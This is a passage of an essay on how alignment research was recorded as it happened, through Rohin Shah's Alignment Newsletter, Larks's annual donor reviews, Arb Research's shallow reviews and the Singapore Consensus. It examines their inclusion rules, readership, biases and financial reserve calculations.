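# Newsletters, literature reviews and agenda surveys as records of alignment research made at the time

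## What running records of alignment research are and who wrote them

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. In the mid-2010s, only a handful of organisations did it. By the end of 2025, a team listing a single year's work began with more than 3,000 links. Since 2016, a few people have tried to record this research as it appeared. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started a weekly newsletter in 2018. Someone writing as Larks reviewed each year's research for donors. Gavin Leech and colleagues have published yearly lists of what people in the field are working on, and several groups have mapped its open problems. These documents are now historical evidence, and their reliability depends on how people compiled them.

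A running record is a newsletter, review, survey or map that somebody compiles while the research it describes is still under way. A later history is written by someone who already knows the outcome, and who selects and explains events in light of it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the latest of the yearly lists, illustrates the difference. It has 44 entries under sparse coding, a method that breaks a neural network's internal activity into separate features a person can read. Under Google DeepMind, it lists a report in which one of the company's teams published negative results for the method and made it a lower priority. At the end of 2025, the compilers could not know which of these two facts would matter. A historian in 2035 will know, and will probably give that one much more space.

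### Whose alignment research

The definition at the top is a working one, because each record draws the field's boundary in a different place. In *An alignment journal*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a new periodical for the field and called "AI Alignment" a broad and often contested label. A commenter objected to the label, pointing out that much foundational work has nothing to do with giving AI human values and that some of it studies which systems would be safe merely because they do not pursue goals without restraint.

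Arb Research, a consultancy, uses the wider term "AI safety", which it defines as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. It excludes misuse, policy, strategy and AI rights. The largest heading in its review, with 57 outputs, is red-teaming, in which researchers attack current models to see what goes wrong. Few of those papers would interest the new Alignment Journal, whose editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted. They decline attack results that do not engage with theory, and they also decline most evals, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A count of "alignment papers in 2025" would therefore differ greatly between the two definitions.

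A research agenda is a line of work joined by shared aims, methods or people, usually spanning several papers and often several organisations. Arb Research uses the term loosely, which makes some efforts look more alike than they are. At one end, it puts Anthropic's Circuits work, a coherent programme in interpretability, the effort to find out what a trained model computes internally. At the other end is "iterative alignment", which means nudging models by optimising their output. Arb estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff do this work across most of the large AI companies. These people have no leader, and in the compilers' view they hardly think of themselves as a group.

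### Where the work appeared

In most sciences, the contents pages of journals serve as a record of research. No journal covered all of alignment research, so anyone following the field had to check half a dozen places.

Researchers posted alignment papers to arXiv, an open server for work that has not yet been peer reviewed, where no label distinguished them from other machine learning papers. When Arb Research searched arXiv for the word "alignment", the results included papers on indexing sequences, which the team had to remove.

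Much of the thinking about alignment was never written up as a paper. It appeared on LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and AI, and later on the AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team built for researchers. The Forum opened on 29 October 2018 after two months of public testing (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). It replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum, named after mathematical and philosophical work on what agents, goals and decisions are.

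Only members could post directly on the new Alignment Forum, and at the start there were between 50 and 100 of them. The software also copied everything they posted there to LessWrong. A newcomer could publish on LessWrong, but the post reached the Forum only if someone with the power to promote it did so. A compiler who reads only the Forum therefore sees work that has already been mildly filtered. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in just under three years, or nearly two posts a day.

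The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. It carried the Larks reviews and much of the discussion about funding. OpenAI, DeepMind and others published on their own blogs. Researchers also shared Google documents with one another and talked on Discord, a chat service. The 2025 review mostly left out such material, used only public information, and acknowledged being "off by some additional unknown factor" as a result.

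The existing academic venues did not fill the gap. The founders of the Alignment Journal assessed them in their plan for the journal. Traditional journals are slow and expensive, and their editors often do not know the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences are faster but favour short-term capability gains, and their reviewers are few and rushed. Workshops filter submissions poorly and do not offer formal publication. Forums and preprints are very quick, but usually only the most popular work there gets deep expert review.

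The new journal will not replace the running records soon. In 2026 its editors were still inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. They decline surveys "without deep synthesis" and most benchmark papers. The journal also plans to have a reviewer write a short public guide to each accepted paper, covering its strengths, its weaknesses, its relation to earlier work and the readers it would suit. Shah had been writing something similar since 2018 for papers that no venue had formally accepted.

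### Four kinds of record

The *Alignment Newsletter* is the best known of these records. By May 2022 it had over 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Alignment Newsletter*. The *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, which Robert Miles recorded from the written issues, ended with number 173 on 21 July 2022. The annual reviews by Larks cover 2016 to 2021.

The agenda surveys began in 2023, after Larks had stopped. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* was meant for researchers new to the field, policy people looking for someone to talk to, and funders who wanted to see what was already funded. Its compilers were not specialists in most of what they covered. They spent about an hour on each entry, and about two hours for the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. In reply to a comment on the 2025 review, one of them said they were thinking of updating it continuously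 instead of once a year.

Maps of the field vary more in form and come from many different groups. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a current example. It sets out problems that need work, such as evaluating systems or defining what a system is for. In 2025, Arb Research listed a Singapore Consensus among other reviews of the field.

| Kind | Record and maker | Years | Intended reader | Unit of record | Frequency |
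|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | Alignment Newsletter: Rohin Shah, with contributors | 2018–2022 | Technical alignment researchers | A paper or post | Weekly, with gaps |
| Annual review | AI alignment reviews: Larks (pseudonym) | 2016–2021 | Donors | An organisation, with its papers underneath | Yearly |
| Agenda survey | Shallow reviews: Gavin Leech and colleagues; Arb Research in 2025 | 2023–2025 | New researchers, policy people, funders | A research agenda | Yearly |
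| Map | Singapore Consensus: a large group of contributors | 2025 and 2026 | Researchers and policymakers | A research problem | Occasional editions |

The unit of record is what one entry describes, and it mostly depends on who the record is for. Donors give money to organisations, so Larks wrote about organisations. A researcher deciding what to read needs entries on papers. Someone choosing a career needs entries on lines of work and the people behind them, while a ministry drawing up a research programme needs entries on problems and can do without the people. Each of the four makers wrote for a practical use, and none set out to leave an archive.

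### Five steps between a paper and its place in a record

For every kind of record, someone has to find the work, decide whether to include it, classify it, judge it, and then maintain the record. At any of these steps, a paper can drop out of the record or end up presented differently in it. The accounts of individual records below follow these steps in order.

In an invented example, two doctoral students write *Reward Models Under Pressure* in spring 2025. They train small language models against a reward model, which stands in for human judgement, and measure the point at which the language models learn to score highly without doing the task. The abstract uses the term "reward misspecification" throughout and never uses "alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability". The students put the paper on arXiv, and one of them posts a summary on LessWrong under the heading AI.

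Arb Research searched arXiv for those missing words, so the search misses the paper. The team also collected everything by about 120 AI safety researchers, whatever its wording, but neither student is on that list. The review picks up the paper only through its LessWrong summary, because the team collected all LessWrong posts under AI. If the students had shared their results only in a Discord channel, the review would contain no trace of the paper.

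The inclusion rule is the test, stated or practised, that decides whether a piece of work enters a record. In 2025 a language model screened the links for relevance, and people then went through the remaining ones by hand. About 700 of the more than 2,000 links collected got in. The students' paper has a fair chance of inclusion, since a model gaming its judge is clearly an unintended effect. Stated rules do not always match practice. The compilers wrote that they ignore evals of general capabilities, yet the review has a section on capability evals with 34 outputs, and readers have to guess where the compilers drew the line.

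The same paper might not have met Shah's criteria for the newsletter. In *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective*, Shah (2021) explained that the newsletter had become more selective, and that the choice of articles now depended partly on how well they agreed with Shah's own understanding of alignment and on what other researchers would gain from knowing about them. Shah gave an example close to the students' case, saying that incremental progress on learning from human feedback could be very important and still not be worth telling colleagues about. A paper's absence from the newsletter is therefore weak evidence that it was poor.

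After deciding to include the students' paper, a compiler has to place it in the record's taxonomy, the set of categories under which entries are filed. The 2025 review has about 70 agendas, and the paper would fit under "RL safety", which covers systems that learn from rewards, and also under the branch of iterative alignment that deals with changing a model after its main training. The review's compilers allowed a work to appear in more than one place, so a careless reader may count the paper twice. Larks would have filed it under the first author's organisation. In the Singapore Consensus it could appear only as a reference under a research problem, perhaps the one about specifying a system's purpose. Anyone who wants to compare the records has to build a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one record to those of another. The match is never exact, because one record sorts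 papers by agenda, another by organisation and another by problem.

Compilers assess the paper in very different ways. In the 2025 review it gets one line, with its title and the authors' names, and the assessment is of the agenda it belongs to. For each agenda, the compilers usually set out the theory of change (the chain of steps by which the work is supposed to reduce risk), link to published critiques, estimate how many people are involved, and guess how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to be useful. All of this applies to the two students' paper too, including criticism of papers they have never read.

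In the newsletter, each paper would have received its own summary and opinion. Shah asked readers not to treat these as an evaluation of people's work, because talking with the authors almost always raised Shah's opinion of a paper that had at first seemed middling. A lukewarm opinion in an old issue may therefore mean only that Shah had not yet talked with the authors.

The last step, maintenance, continues after publication and is the easiest to neglect. Soon after the 2025 review appeared, a commenter from AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, reported that the review listed three of the company's outputs under titles that did not exist. The links were correct, but the titles looked as if a language model had invented them. A critique in the same section had a placeholder instead of a link. If this happened to *Reward Models Under Pressure*, the students would have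 to notice the error, report it, and hope that somebody corrected the post, the spreadsheet, the website and the data files. The heading above their paper may not last either. The compilers describe their taxonomy as specific to the year, move agendas with no public output to the bottom of the list, and put those they know to be inactive in a section called "Graveyard".

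## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018–2022

### From a seminar to a mailing list

The *Alignment Newsletter* grew out of an internal reading list at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. Shah (2019) recalled in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that someone at a CHAI seminar proposed taking turns to find new papers and share them. Shah already had a system for this and volunteered to do all of it. To save colleagues more time, Shah added a quick summary of each paper and a note on when it was worth reading.

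Shah sent the emails only within CHAI for a little under two months while he tried out the format. By the fourth email, there were more links than one person could summarise, so he listed some by title only. The first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient. After the announcement, the list grew to 141 people by the second issue.

The early issues reflect these origins. Shah later wrote that only a few subfields had seemed relevant at the start, especially reward learning, in which a system learns what people want from their behaviour or feedback. Shah tried to cover most of the good work in those subfields. The early issues are a less complete record of other alignment research.

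### How a paper got into an issue

Shah found material in other newsletters, on blogs, on Twitter and through Arxiv Sanity, a website that sorts new arXiv papers and recommends some to each user. In issue 1, for example, three of the policy items have "See Import AI" in place of a summary, referring to Jack Clark's newsletter about AI in general.

By April 2019 two of these channels were failing. Twitter kept showing Shah attention-grabbing posts that had nothing to do with research. Arxiv Sanity, the main source of academic papers, had almost stopped working, and Shah did not know why. Readers suggested a Twitter list in date order and the recommendations on Google Scholar's home page. Shah also considered summarising any academic paper that looked interesting, whatever its date. Alignment Forum posts did not depend on either channel, so an academic paper from early 2019 probably had a worse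 chance of appearing in the newsletter than a forum post of the same quality.

Shah took about five minutes to decide whether to include an item, and far longer to read it and write it up. Each item became a row in a spreadsheet, with a category, usually a summary, and often an opinion.

Shah kept the summary and the opinion strictly separate, and explained how in spring 2021. A summary contained only things the authors would agree with, while an opinion contained what Shah believed, whether or not the authors did. Shah often let authors comment on both before publication, and they were usually happy apart from some specific quibbles. But Shah usually left claims that seemed wrong out of the summary, unless they were central to the article. A summary can therefore be more convincing than the paper it describes, and readers can't tell from the newsletter where Shah left something out.

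A script then built the email from the spreadsheet. It stopped with an error if a row had an opinion but no summary, or if it did not recognise the summariser's name. It also produced a public version of each issue and a version for CHAI that added Shah's strong criticisms.

### The spreadsheet and its changelog

In the 2019 retrospective, Shah asked readers to stop thinking of the newsletter as a weekly batch of summaries. He described himself as "the guy who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and who also happened to send out a changelog every week, like the list of changes that programmers publish with each new version of their software.

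This accurately describes how the newsletter worked. A private version of the spreadsheet existed before the first public issue, and the script generated every email from it. The spreadsheet also included a few papers that never appeared in an email.

Shah suggested several ways to use the spreadsheet. Someone starting a literature review could use the summaries in the relevant category to decide what to read in full. Someone who came across a new paper could search for its title first. Searching for a concept was most useful for ideas from outside academia, since Google Scholar already covered the academic ones. Shah did such searches a couple of times a week, often to recall an earlier opinion of a paper. Shah expected other people to get less out of the spreadsheet because the categories were intuitive mainly to the person who had invented them. There is little evidence of how many readers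 used it.

The spreadsheet was never complete. It had no content from before 2018, and Shah called it "pretty good" only for the subfields Shah knew best. One commenter saw significant value in an open, exhaustive database of AI safety research and wondered whether a company such as DeepMind or OpenAI already kept one privately. Shah was 95% confident that nobody did. Shah agreed that such a database would be valuable, but thought a full-time researcher could do more good by doing research than by summarising everything. In 2019 Shah planned to keep adding links to the spreadsheet and let the summaries fall behind, so checking whether Shah knew of a paper means searching the spreadsheet as well as the emails.

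### Who read it and what it cost

Shah published figures for the newsletter in April 2019 and again in April 2021.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | About 4% |
| People opening an issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| People clicking a link (calculated from the rates) | About 90–130 | About 100 |

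The number of people opening an issue doubled in two years, but the number who clicked on any link hardly changed. Shah attributed the falling click-through rate partly to longer summaries, which made reading the original less necessary, and partly to fewer items per issue. By 2021, a larger share of the people who opened an issue knew a paper only through the newsletter, unless they found it elsewhere.

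Most subscribers did not work in the field. Shah estimated that even if most technical and policy researchers in AI safety had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889. Shah also looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk (risks to humanity's survival). Four belonged to the community concerned with such risks, and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Three were students, three were interested in AI and existential risk, and two worked with AI start-ups. Shah could not easily find the remaining five. Shah had met eight of the 25 and heard of two more.

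A commenter tried to explain the total by estimating how many people were considering a career in the field. If effective altruism had about 10,000 members, and a survey showed that about 16% of them thought AI risk a top priority, the number might be perhaps 1,000. Shah found this roughly plausible but would have guessed 100 to 200.

Shah received a comment on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks, not counting those from one colleague at CHAI. On LessWrong's *Alignment Newsletter* page, 34 of the first 52 issues listed have no comments. Shah could not tell whether the lack of feedback meant that readers agreed. With so few comments, readers were unlikely to point out errors in the early issues publicly.

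A survey in spring 2021 drew 66 responses, and people in the field were more likely to answer than typical readers. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the newsletter 4.47 overall, the regular summaries 4.27 and the opinions 3.95. Shah had called the opinions "probably the key feature" in 2019. In their own words, respondents most often said that the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles that were not on the Alignment Forum.

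Each issue took 15 to 20 hours in 2019. Two new writers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, contributed two to five of those hours. Ngo joined in September 2018, and Hendrycks joined soon afterwards and covered robustness and uncertainty. Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year, which fits 52 issues at about 15 hours each. Shah would have spent about half of that time reading and summarising papers anyway. The other 300 to 400 hours were about as much as Shah had spent on two research projects combined.

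The workload soon became too much for three people. In the summer of 2019 the newsletter came out only every two weeks, and in August Shah called for contributors. By late September, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), the newsletter had eight active summarisers and a formal application process, and everyone who helped could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. The weekly schedule returned, but by April 2021 more than half of the nine contributors had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote only occasionally. Shah was again writing most of the content, and did not mind because by then the newsletter was mainly about Shah's own views.

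### What Shah left out, and why

#### Strong criticism

Shah decided before the launch not to publish strong critiques of particular pieces of research, mainly because talking with a paper's authors improved a negative view of it about 90% of the time, by Shah's estimate. Shah also did not want to alienate anyone, and wanted to give space to opposing views because the newsletter probably influenced many people in the field.

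Shah acknowledged that this policy had drawbacks. A writer who holds back part of an opinion is more likely to give a false impression, and disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress. Shah answered that the disagreement could happen elsewhere, such as on the Alignment Forum, by email, in conversation, or in CHAI's version of the newsletter.

The newsletter did publish milder disagreement. In issue 1, Shah wrote that a post by Stuart Armstrong on corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) seemed to reflect a misunderstanding of Paul Christiano's version of the idea. In issue 94, Shah liked John Wentworth's account of alignment as a problem of translation between human and machine concepts, but doubted that translation was the central problem. Public readers could therefore learn that Shah disagreed with a post, but not always how strongly.

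#### Agent foundations

Shah openly said that he left out good work on agent foundations because it was hard to understand. Issue 1 of the *Alignment Newsletter* lists three such posts by title only, two of them by Alex Appel. Two years later, issue 94 listed Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* by title only, but included summaries of eight other pieces. When a reader asked for a yearly overview, Shah pointed to the annual literature review, partly because it might include an agent foundations paper that the newsletter had not summarised.

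There were later exceptions. In 2020, Shah devoted a whole issue to Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment. The headline topic of issue 163 was finite factored sets, a framework for reasoning about cause and time. Both were large bodies of work that other researchers were discussing. A short technical post in the same area was much less likely to get a summary.

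#### Work that did not fit Shah's views

In the first year, Shah was new to the field and changed opinions every couple of months. Those views settled soon after the first retrospective, and agreement with them then began to influence which articles Shah chose. Shah had also become interested in far more subfields than one person could follow, and so stopped covering a few areas thoroughly and instead made quick judgements about which papers looked exciting. As a result, Shah summarised fewer articles per issue in 2021 than in 2019, although the field had grown. Shah warned that other researchers would probably choose quite different articles, especially among academic papers.

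Shah's rule in spring 2021 was to include an article only if it offered a new idea that the newsletter had not covered, there was decent evidence that the idea was true or worth considering, and he could see some way it might help an alignment researcher. He noted that requiring novelty would usually exclude a replication, unless there had been doubts about the original result. The newsletter is therefore unlikely to contain much evidence about which findings held up.

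Shah filtered less strictly for work directly about alignment, and still tried to cover almost every high-quality paper or post on it. Most of the good work that Shah knowingly left out was relevant to alignment but not directly about it, such as machine learning papers on related problems.

### The worry about information cascades

In an information cascade, people adopt a belief because others hold it, and each new believer then makes it look better supported. In Shah's version, nearly everyone in the field reads the newsletter and comes to believe a claim because it appeared there. They then become far too confident because all their colleagues believe it too.

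Shah thought the risk was small. The newsletter covered so much that no single idea was likely to stick with everyone, so only recurring "big" ideas could cause trouble. The most obvious one was Shah's general opposition to the approach to AI safety associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that approach still seemed common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. Shah also doubted that established researchers would adopt a new outlook just because others had.

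One commenter agreed that the risk of a cascade was low, adding that the newsletter clearly separated Shah's opinions from the authors' views, which should discourage uncritical agreement. The commenter also said that people in the field knew about cascades and looked out for them, and that it would be a bad sign if nothing in the newsletter ever became widely accepted. That would mean either that the field was not settling any questions or that the newsletter was leaving out the ideas it might settle on. The commenter suggested having two or more people write separate opinions on the same paper.

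Shah was only partly persuaded, because journalists also write under their own names and many readers still believe them uncritically. Most of those readers aren't experts, but Shah worried that researchers reading about a distant subfield aren't experts in it either. Shah welcomed wide agreement with opinions that were right, but saw a danger in readers also accepting the ones that were wrong.

Another reader said they felt less need to correct anything because Shah avoided strong negative opinions. Shah had adopted this policy partly to prevent cascades, but it seems to have also discouraged corrections that might have stopped them.

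Nobody in these discussions had measured whether readers' beliefs changed. Shah's best evidence, the survival of the Bostrom and Yudkowsky view, concerns a question on which many researchers had made up their minds before 2018. It is weak evidence about newcomers, who had no earlier opinion. A cascade also became more likely after 2019, because the audience nearly tripled while the number of people clicking through stayed flat, and Shah began to select for agreement. The extra contributors did not provide the second opinions that the commenter had wanted. In issue 94, Shah wrote seven of the eight summaries and someone called Zach wrote the other, and no paper received more than one opinion. A historian who finds many researchers repeating one of Shah's judgements around 2021 should check whether they reached it independently.

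### An early issue and a late one

Issue 1 and issue 173, the last, show how much the newsletter changed.

| | Issue 1, April 2018 | Issue 173, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entries | 21 | 14 |
| Papers, posts and guides with a summary | 8 | 6 |
| Research entries with a title only | 9 | None |
| Highlights | 3 | 2 |
| Main headings below the highlights | Technical AI alignment; near-term concerns; AI strategy and policy; AI capabilities; news | Technical AI alignment; field building; other progress in AI; news |
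| Longest summary | About 240 words | More than 400 words |
| Jobs and fellowships | None | 8 |

The highlights in issue 1 were OpenAI's new charter, Matthew Rahtz's account of trying to reproduce a machine learning paper, and two posts by Jameson Quinn on voting theory. Shah summarised the charter in one sentence, taken mostly from OpenAI, and added an excited opinion about the charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to success. The technical alignment section had six subsections, two of which, agent foundations and reward learning theory, contained only titles.

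The longest summary in the issue covered a paper outside the highlights, by Abhinav Verma and colleagues, who trained a system to drive a simulated racing car using a short, human-readable program instead of a neural network. The program did almost as well as a neural network on the original track and much better on a new one. In his opinion on the paper, Shah said he wanted people to read it but admitted to being "a bit biased" because he had thought a lot about the area.

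Both highlights in issue 173 were about large language models from DeepMind, where Shah was working by then. One covered Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The other covered a paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues on how best to use a fixed amount of computing power.

A computing budget C has to be divided between the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D. Shah assumed that the best choices grow as powers of the budget, with N proportional to C^a and D to C^b. Since computation is proportional to N times D, a and b must add up to 1. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways and got 0.46, 0.49 and 0.5. Shah rounded both a and b to 0.5, which means that ten times the computing power should be used for a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much data. An earlier paper had put a at 0.74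 and b at 0.26, which would mean a model 5.5 times as large with only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team tested their answer by building Chinchilla, which used the same computing power for training as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide variety of measures.

Shah distinguished between "advertisement" summaries, which give the problem and the result so that readers can decide whether to open the paper, and "explanation" summaries, which also give the key insight so that they don't need to. Issue 1 consists mostly of advertisements. The Chinchilla summary is an explanation and includes a note on where readers can safely stop. Copies of it differ in a way that matters to anyone quoting it. The text published with the audio edition of issue 173 of the *Alignment Newsletter* describes existing models as "overtrained", while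 the forum copy has "undertrained", which is correct because the models had seen too little data for their size.

This last issue contained very little alignment research. The only paper under technical alignment was Laura Weidinger and colleagues' survey of harms from language models, and Shah noted that it did not cover alignment risks. The field-building entry was a career guide. A reader who took this issue as a sample of alignment research in mid-2022 would get a badly distorted picture.

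The newsletter's coverage of Gopher was also late. DeepMind (2021) announced the model on 8 December, together with the survey of harms and a third paper that Shah summarised in the same issue. Clark (2021) covered Gopher five days later in *Import AI 277* and presented it as DeepMind's response to OpenAI's GPT-3. Shah's summary came more than seven months after the announcement, following a long break that Shah attributed in issue 172 of the *Alignment Newsletter* to lack of time and some weariness. By then Shah could compare Gopher with Chinchilla, a much smaller model that had outperformed it. Clark's entry is better evidence of how Gopher looked when it appeared, because Shah's was written with some hindsight.

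### What to infer from an entry, a gap or a mild opinion

An entry in the newsletter shows that Shah knew of a work by the date of the issue. In 2018 it may show nothing more, because so many entries were only titles. A summary shows that Shah thought the work deserved hours of attention. In 2021 Shah chose highlights by asking whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading the piece, so an important paper for specialists could be left out. Shah also had personal connections to some of the work covered. Issue 94 summarizes lessons from interviews in which Shah was an interviewee, a fact disclosed in the opinion. Shah worried about the lack of a fresh perspective on Shah's own posts and had no easy solution.

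The significance of a paper's absence from the newsletter depends on the year and the subject. Shah at first listed many papers without summarising them, but later stopped because hardly anyone seemed to click on the links. If a reward learning paper was missing from both the emails and the spreadsheet in 2018, Shah probably had not found it or had thought it poor. In 2021, Shah could easily have seen such a paper and thought it good, but left it out as less exciting than others. For agent foundations, a missing summary is almost no evidence of quality in any year. An absence is most informative for a paper or post directly about alignment, since Shah tried to cover nearly all the good ones, though even then it reflects one person's judgement, possibly made in five minutes.

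Mild opinions are the hardest to interpret, because Shah may have liked the work, had no strong feelings about it, or disagreed sharply and raised the criticism at CHAI instead. The best public place to check is Shah's comments on the Alignment Forum, which Shah used for stronger disagreements. Shah doubted that the opinions from August 2018 would have lasted until August 2019, but in 2021 still agreed with most of those from August 2019. An early opinion is therefore much better evidence of what a well-read newcomer thought that week than of Shah's considered view.

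## The annual literature reviews written for donors, 2016–2021

Larks, who worked in finance, reviewed the field for donors. Each year Larks compared what AI safety organisations had produced with what they had spent, and ended with a decision about Larks's own donation. Larks likened this work to GiveWell's evaluations of global health charities and to a securities analyst's research on companies for potential investors.

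As far as Larks knew in 2016, nobody else was comparing these organisations with one another. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had assessed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and given it $500,000, but had not compared it with any alternative. Owen Cotton-Barratt had published reasons for donating to MIRI, but was a fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and could not properly donate to an employer, so donors could not infer from this choice whether MIRI or FHI was better.

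### Judging research without a unit of output

Larks judged each organisation by reading its papers, forming an overall opinion of them, and weighing that opinion against the organisation's budget. None of the 2016, 2018 and 2021 editions gives a number for any organisation's output. Larks had no unit like the extra years of life GiveWell can count or the profits an analyst can count, because nobody can measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI.

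The 2016 review shows most openly how Larks weighed organizations against each other. Larks listed the year's most valuable papers, including MIRI's paper on logical induction, which concerns how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Larks explained it as a financial market in which traders buy and sell securities that pay out if a statement is true, and a good reasoner sets prices that no trader can exploit very much. FHI's best entry was its work with DeepMind on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Larks thought FHI's research was more likely to be useful because it addressed the problem more directly, and FHI had spent less, about $1.4 million against MIRI's $1.75 million. MIRI still received the larger donation. The deciding factor seems to have been replaceability, meaning whether somebody with no interest in safety would have done the same work anyway.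 Larks believed that if MIRI stopped, nobody would take over its research.

Larks also had to choose between judging organisations and judging people. A donor who admired logical induction, for example, could have paid its lead author, Scott Garrabrant, directly. Larks preferred organisations because the prospect of losing donations keeps them accountable. By 2021 Larks also argued that funders who look for brilliant individuals tend to overfund good talkers and people they already know. As a concession to those who preferred to judge people, Larks had started asking organisations who had joined or left, and found them much more willing to announce arrivals than departures.

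### How Larks put together the 2021 edition

The last edition covers work from 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021, because Larks published in December, before all of that month's papers were out. Larks sometimes added an older paper that an earlier edition had missed, and the 2021 list of sources includes one from November 2019. Larks made no such exceptions for papers published after the cutoff. Anthropic's first publication came out one day late, so Larks held it over for the next edition, which never appeared.

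Larks found the work mainly by checking organisations' websites and emailing them a few simple questions, and kept the results in a spreadsheet. Larks complained that many organisations did not upload research they had already published, and that some sites contained wrong information. Larks also had no access to most of the private Google documents in which researchers discussed ideas.

The review lists each paper under its first author's organisation, names the other organisations involved, and tags the paper by subject so that readers can search for a topic across organisations. Work by people outside the reviewed organisations went into a section called "Other Research", where Larks admitted skipping a lot, including much good work on the Alignment Forum. Larks noted a co-author from a reviewed organisation on 11 of the section's 20 entries. An independent researcher was therefore much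 less likely to be included than someone employed by a reviewed organisation.

Most entries are a paragraph long and combine a summary with an opinion. Unlike Shah, Larks did not keep the two apart. The entry on a paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues, filed under FHI, shows what a careful reader could add. The paper describes a system that learns by imitating a teacher. It keeps several plausible models of the teacher and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model assigns a 90% probability to the teacher braking and 10% to accelerating, and another assigns 60% and 40%. The imitator brakes with probability 60%, accelerates with probability 10%, and asks the teacher in the remaining 30% of cases. It asks less often as it learns which model is right.

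Larks called this an excellent paper but doubted that the true model of the teacher would be among those considered plausible at the start, as the proofs require. Larks also noted that the authors' forum post presented the work as an answer to mesa-optimisers, learned systems that develop goals of their own, while the paper did not contain the string "mesa". Larks suspected that reviewers had influenced the omission. A search of academic papers for the term would miss this one, but the review records the connection.

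Before publishing, Larks sent the draft sections to the organisations they described, at least 22 of them in 2021. The organisations could then correct mistakes, but they could also argue for a kinder verdict, and readers cannot see what changed as a result.

In 2021 Larks also asked organisations which other group they would most like to see funded. By far the most common answer was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects. The second most common was a vague one, "something that seems underfunded". Larks recognised that some respondents might hope for money from the fund, but thought most of the answers were honest.

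The donation decision comes at the end, in rot13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. MIRI becomes ZVEV, and applying the cipher again restores it. Larks wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before seeing anyone else's. This is a more practical defence against the information cascades that worried Shah than anything in the newsletter. Historians who use an ordinary text search, however, will not find the passages that explain who got the money and why.

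### Reserves as a measure of urgency

Good research did not by itself make an organisation a good place to donate, since it might already have had more money than it could use. Larks therefore estimated how long each one could keep going:

reserves = (cash and grants) / (next year's budget)

AI Safety Support, which coached people early in their careers, had about $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000 in 2022. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.7 years. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours had $6.6 million and planned to spend $3.6 million, which gives about 1.8 years.

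Larks partly discounted charities' claims to need donations when they wanted much more than 18 months of reserves. A charity with enough money for a year in December can add whatever it raises during the giving season, then raise more the next year. Extra reserves tie up money that could have paid for work now, and they free a charity from having to convince donors of its value. By this test, AI Safety Support needed money soon, while 80,000 Hours had slightly too much in reserve for its need to be urgent.

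In the 2018 edition, Larks argued that if donors accept smaller reserves than a charity wants, the charity may cut its activities to make the money last. Donors then think the charity needs even less in reserve because its budget is smaller. The process repeats until the budget reaches zero and the money has gone to groups that spend it faster, which Larks considered a good outcome.

One weakness of the formula is that it divides reserves by planned spending. The table adds a column that divides the same reserves by what each organisation actually spent in 2021.

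| Organisation | Cash and pledges | Planned for 2022 | Spent in 2021 | Years at planned budget | Years at 2021 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support | $440,000 | $650,000 | $170,000 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| AI Impacts | $340,000 | $650,000 | $240,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | $6.6m | $3.6m | $3.0m | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| MIRI | $30m | $6m | about $7.5m | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| CHAI | $11m | $1.75m | $1.25m | 6.3 | 8.8 |

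(Larks gave 5.2 years for MIRI and 6.2 for CHAI, presumably from unrounded figures.)

AI Safety Support and AI Impacts, which researched how AI might develop, looked short of money mainly because they hoped to grow quickly. Neither was in immediate danger at its existing size. MIRI looked richer because it planned to spend less. Larks warned that the figures were only suggestive and, in several entries, called the calculation "very naïve".

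The formula hardly worked for some groups. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute had to set aside several years' pay for each person it hired and said that "runway" was not a meaningful idea for it. Rethink Priorities, a research consultancy, held $5.48 million but could not use restricted grants for its running costs, and estimated that it had 16 months of runway.

### What the purpose made visible

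#### Papers and track records

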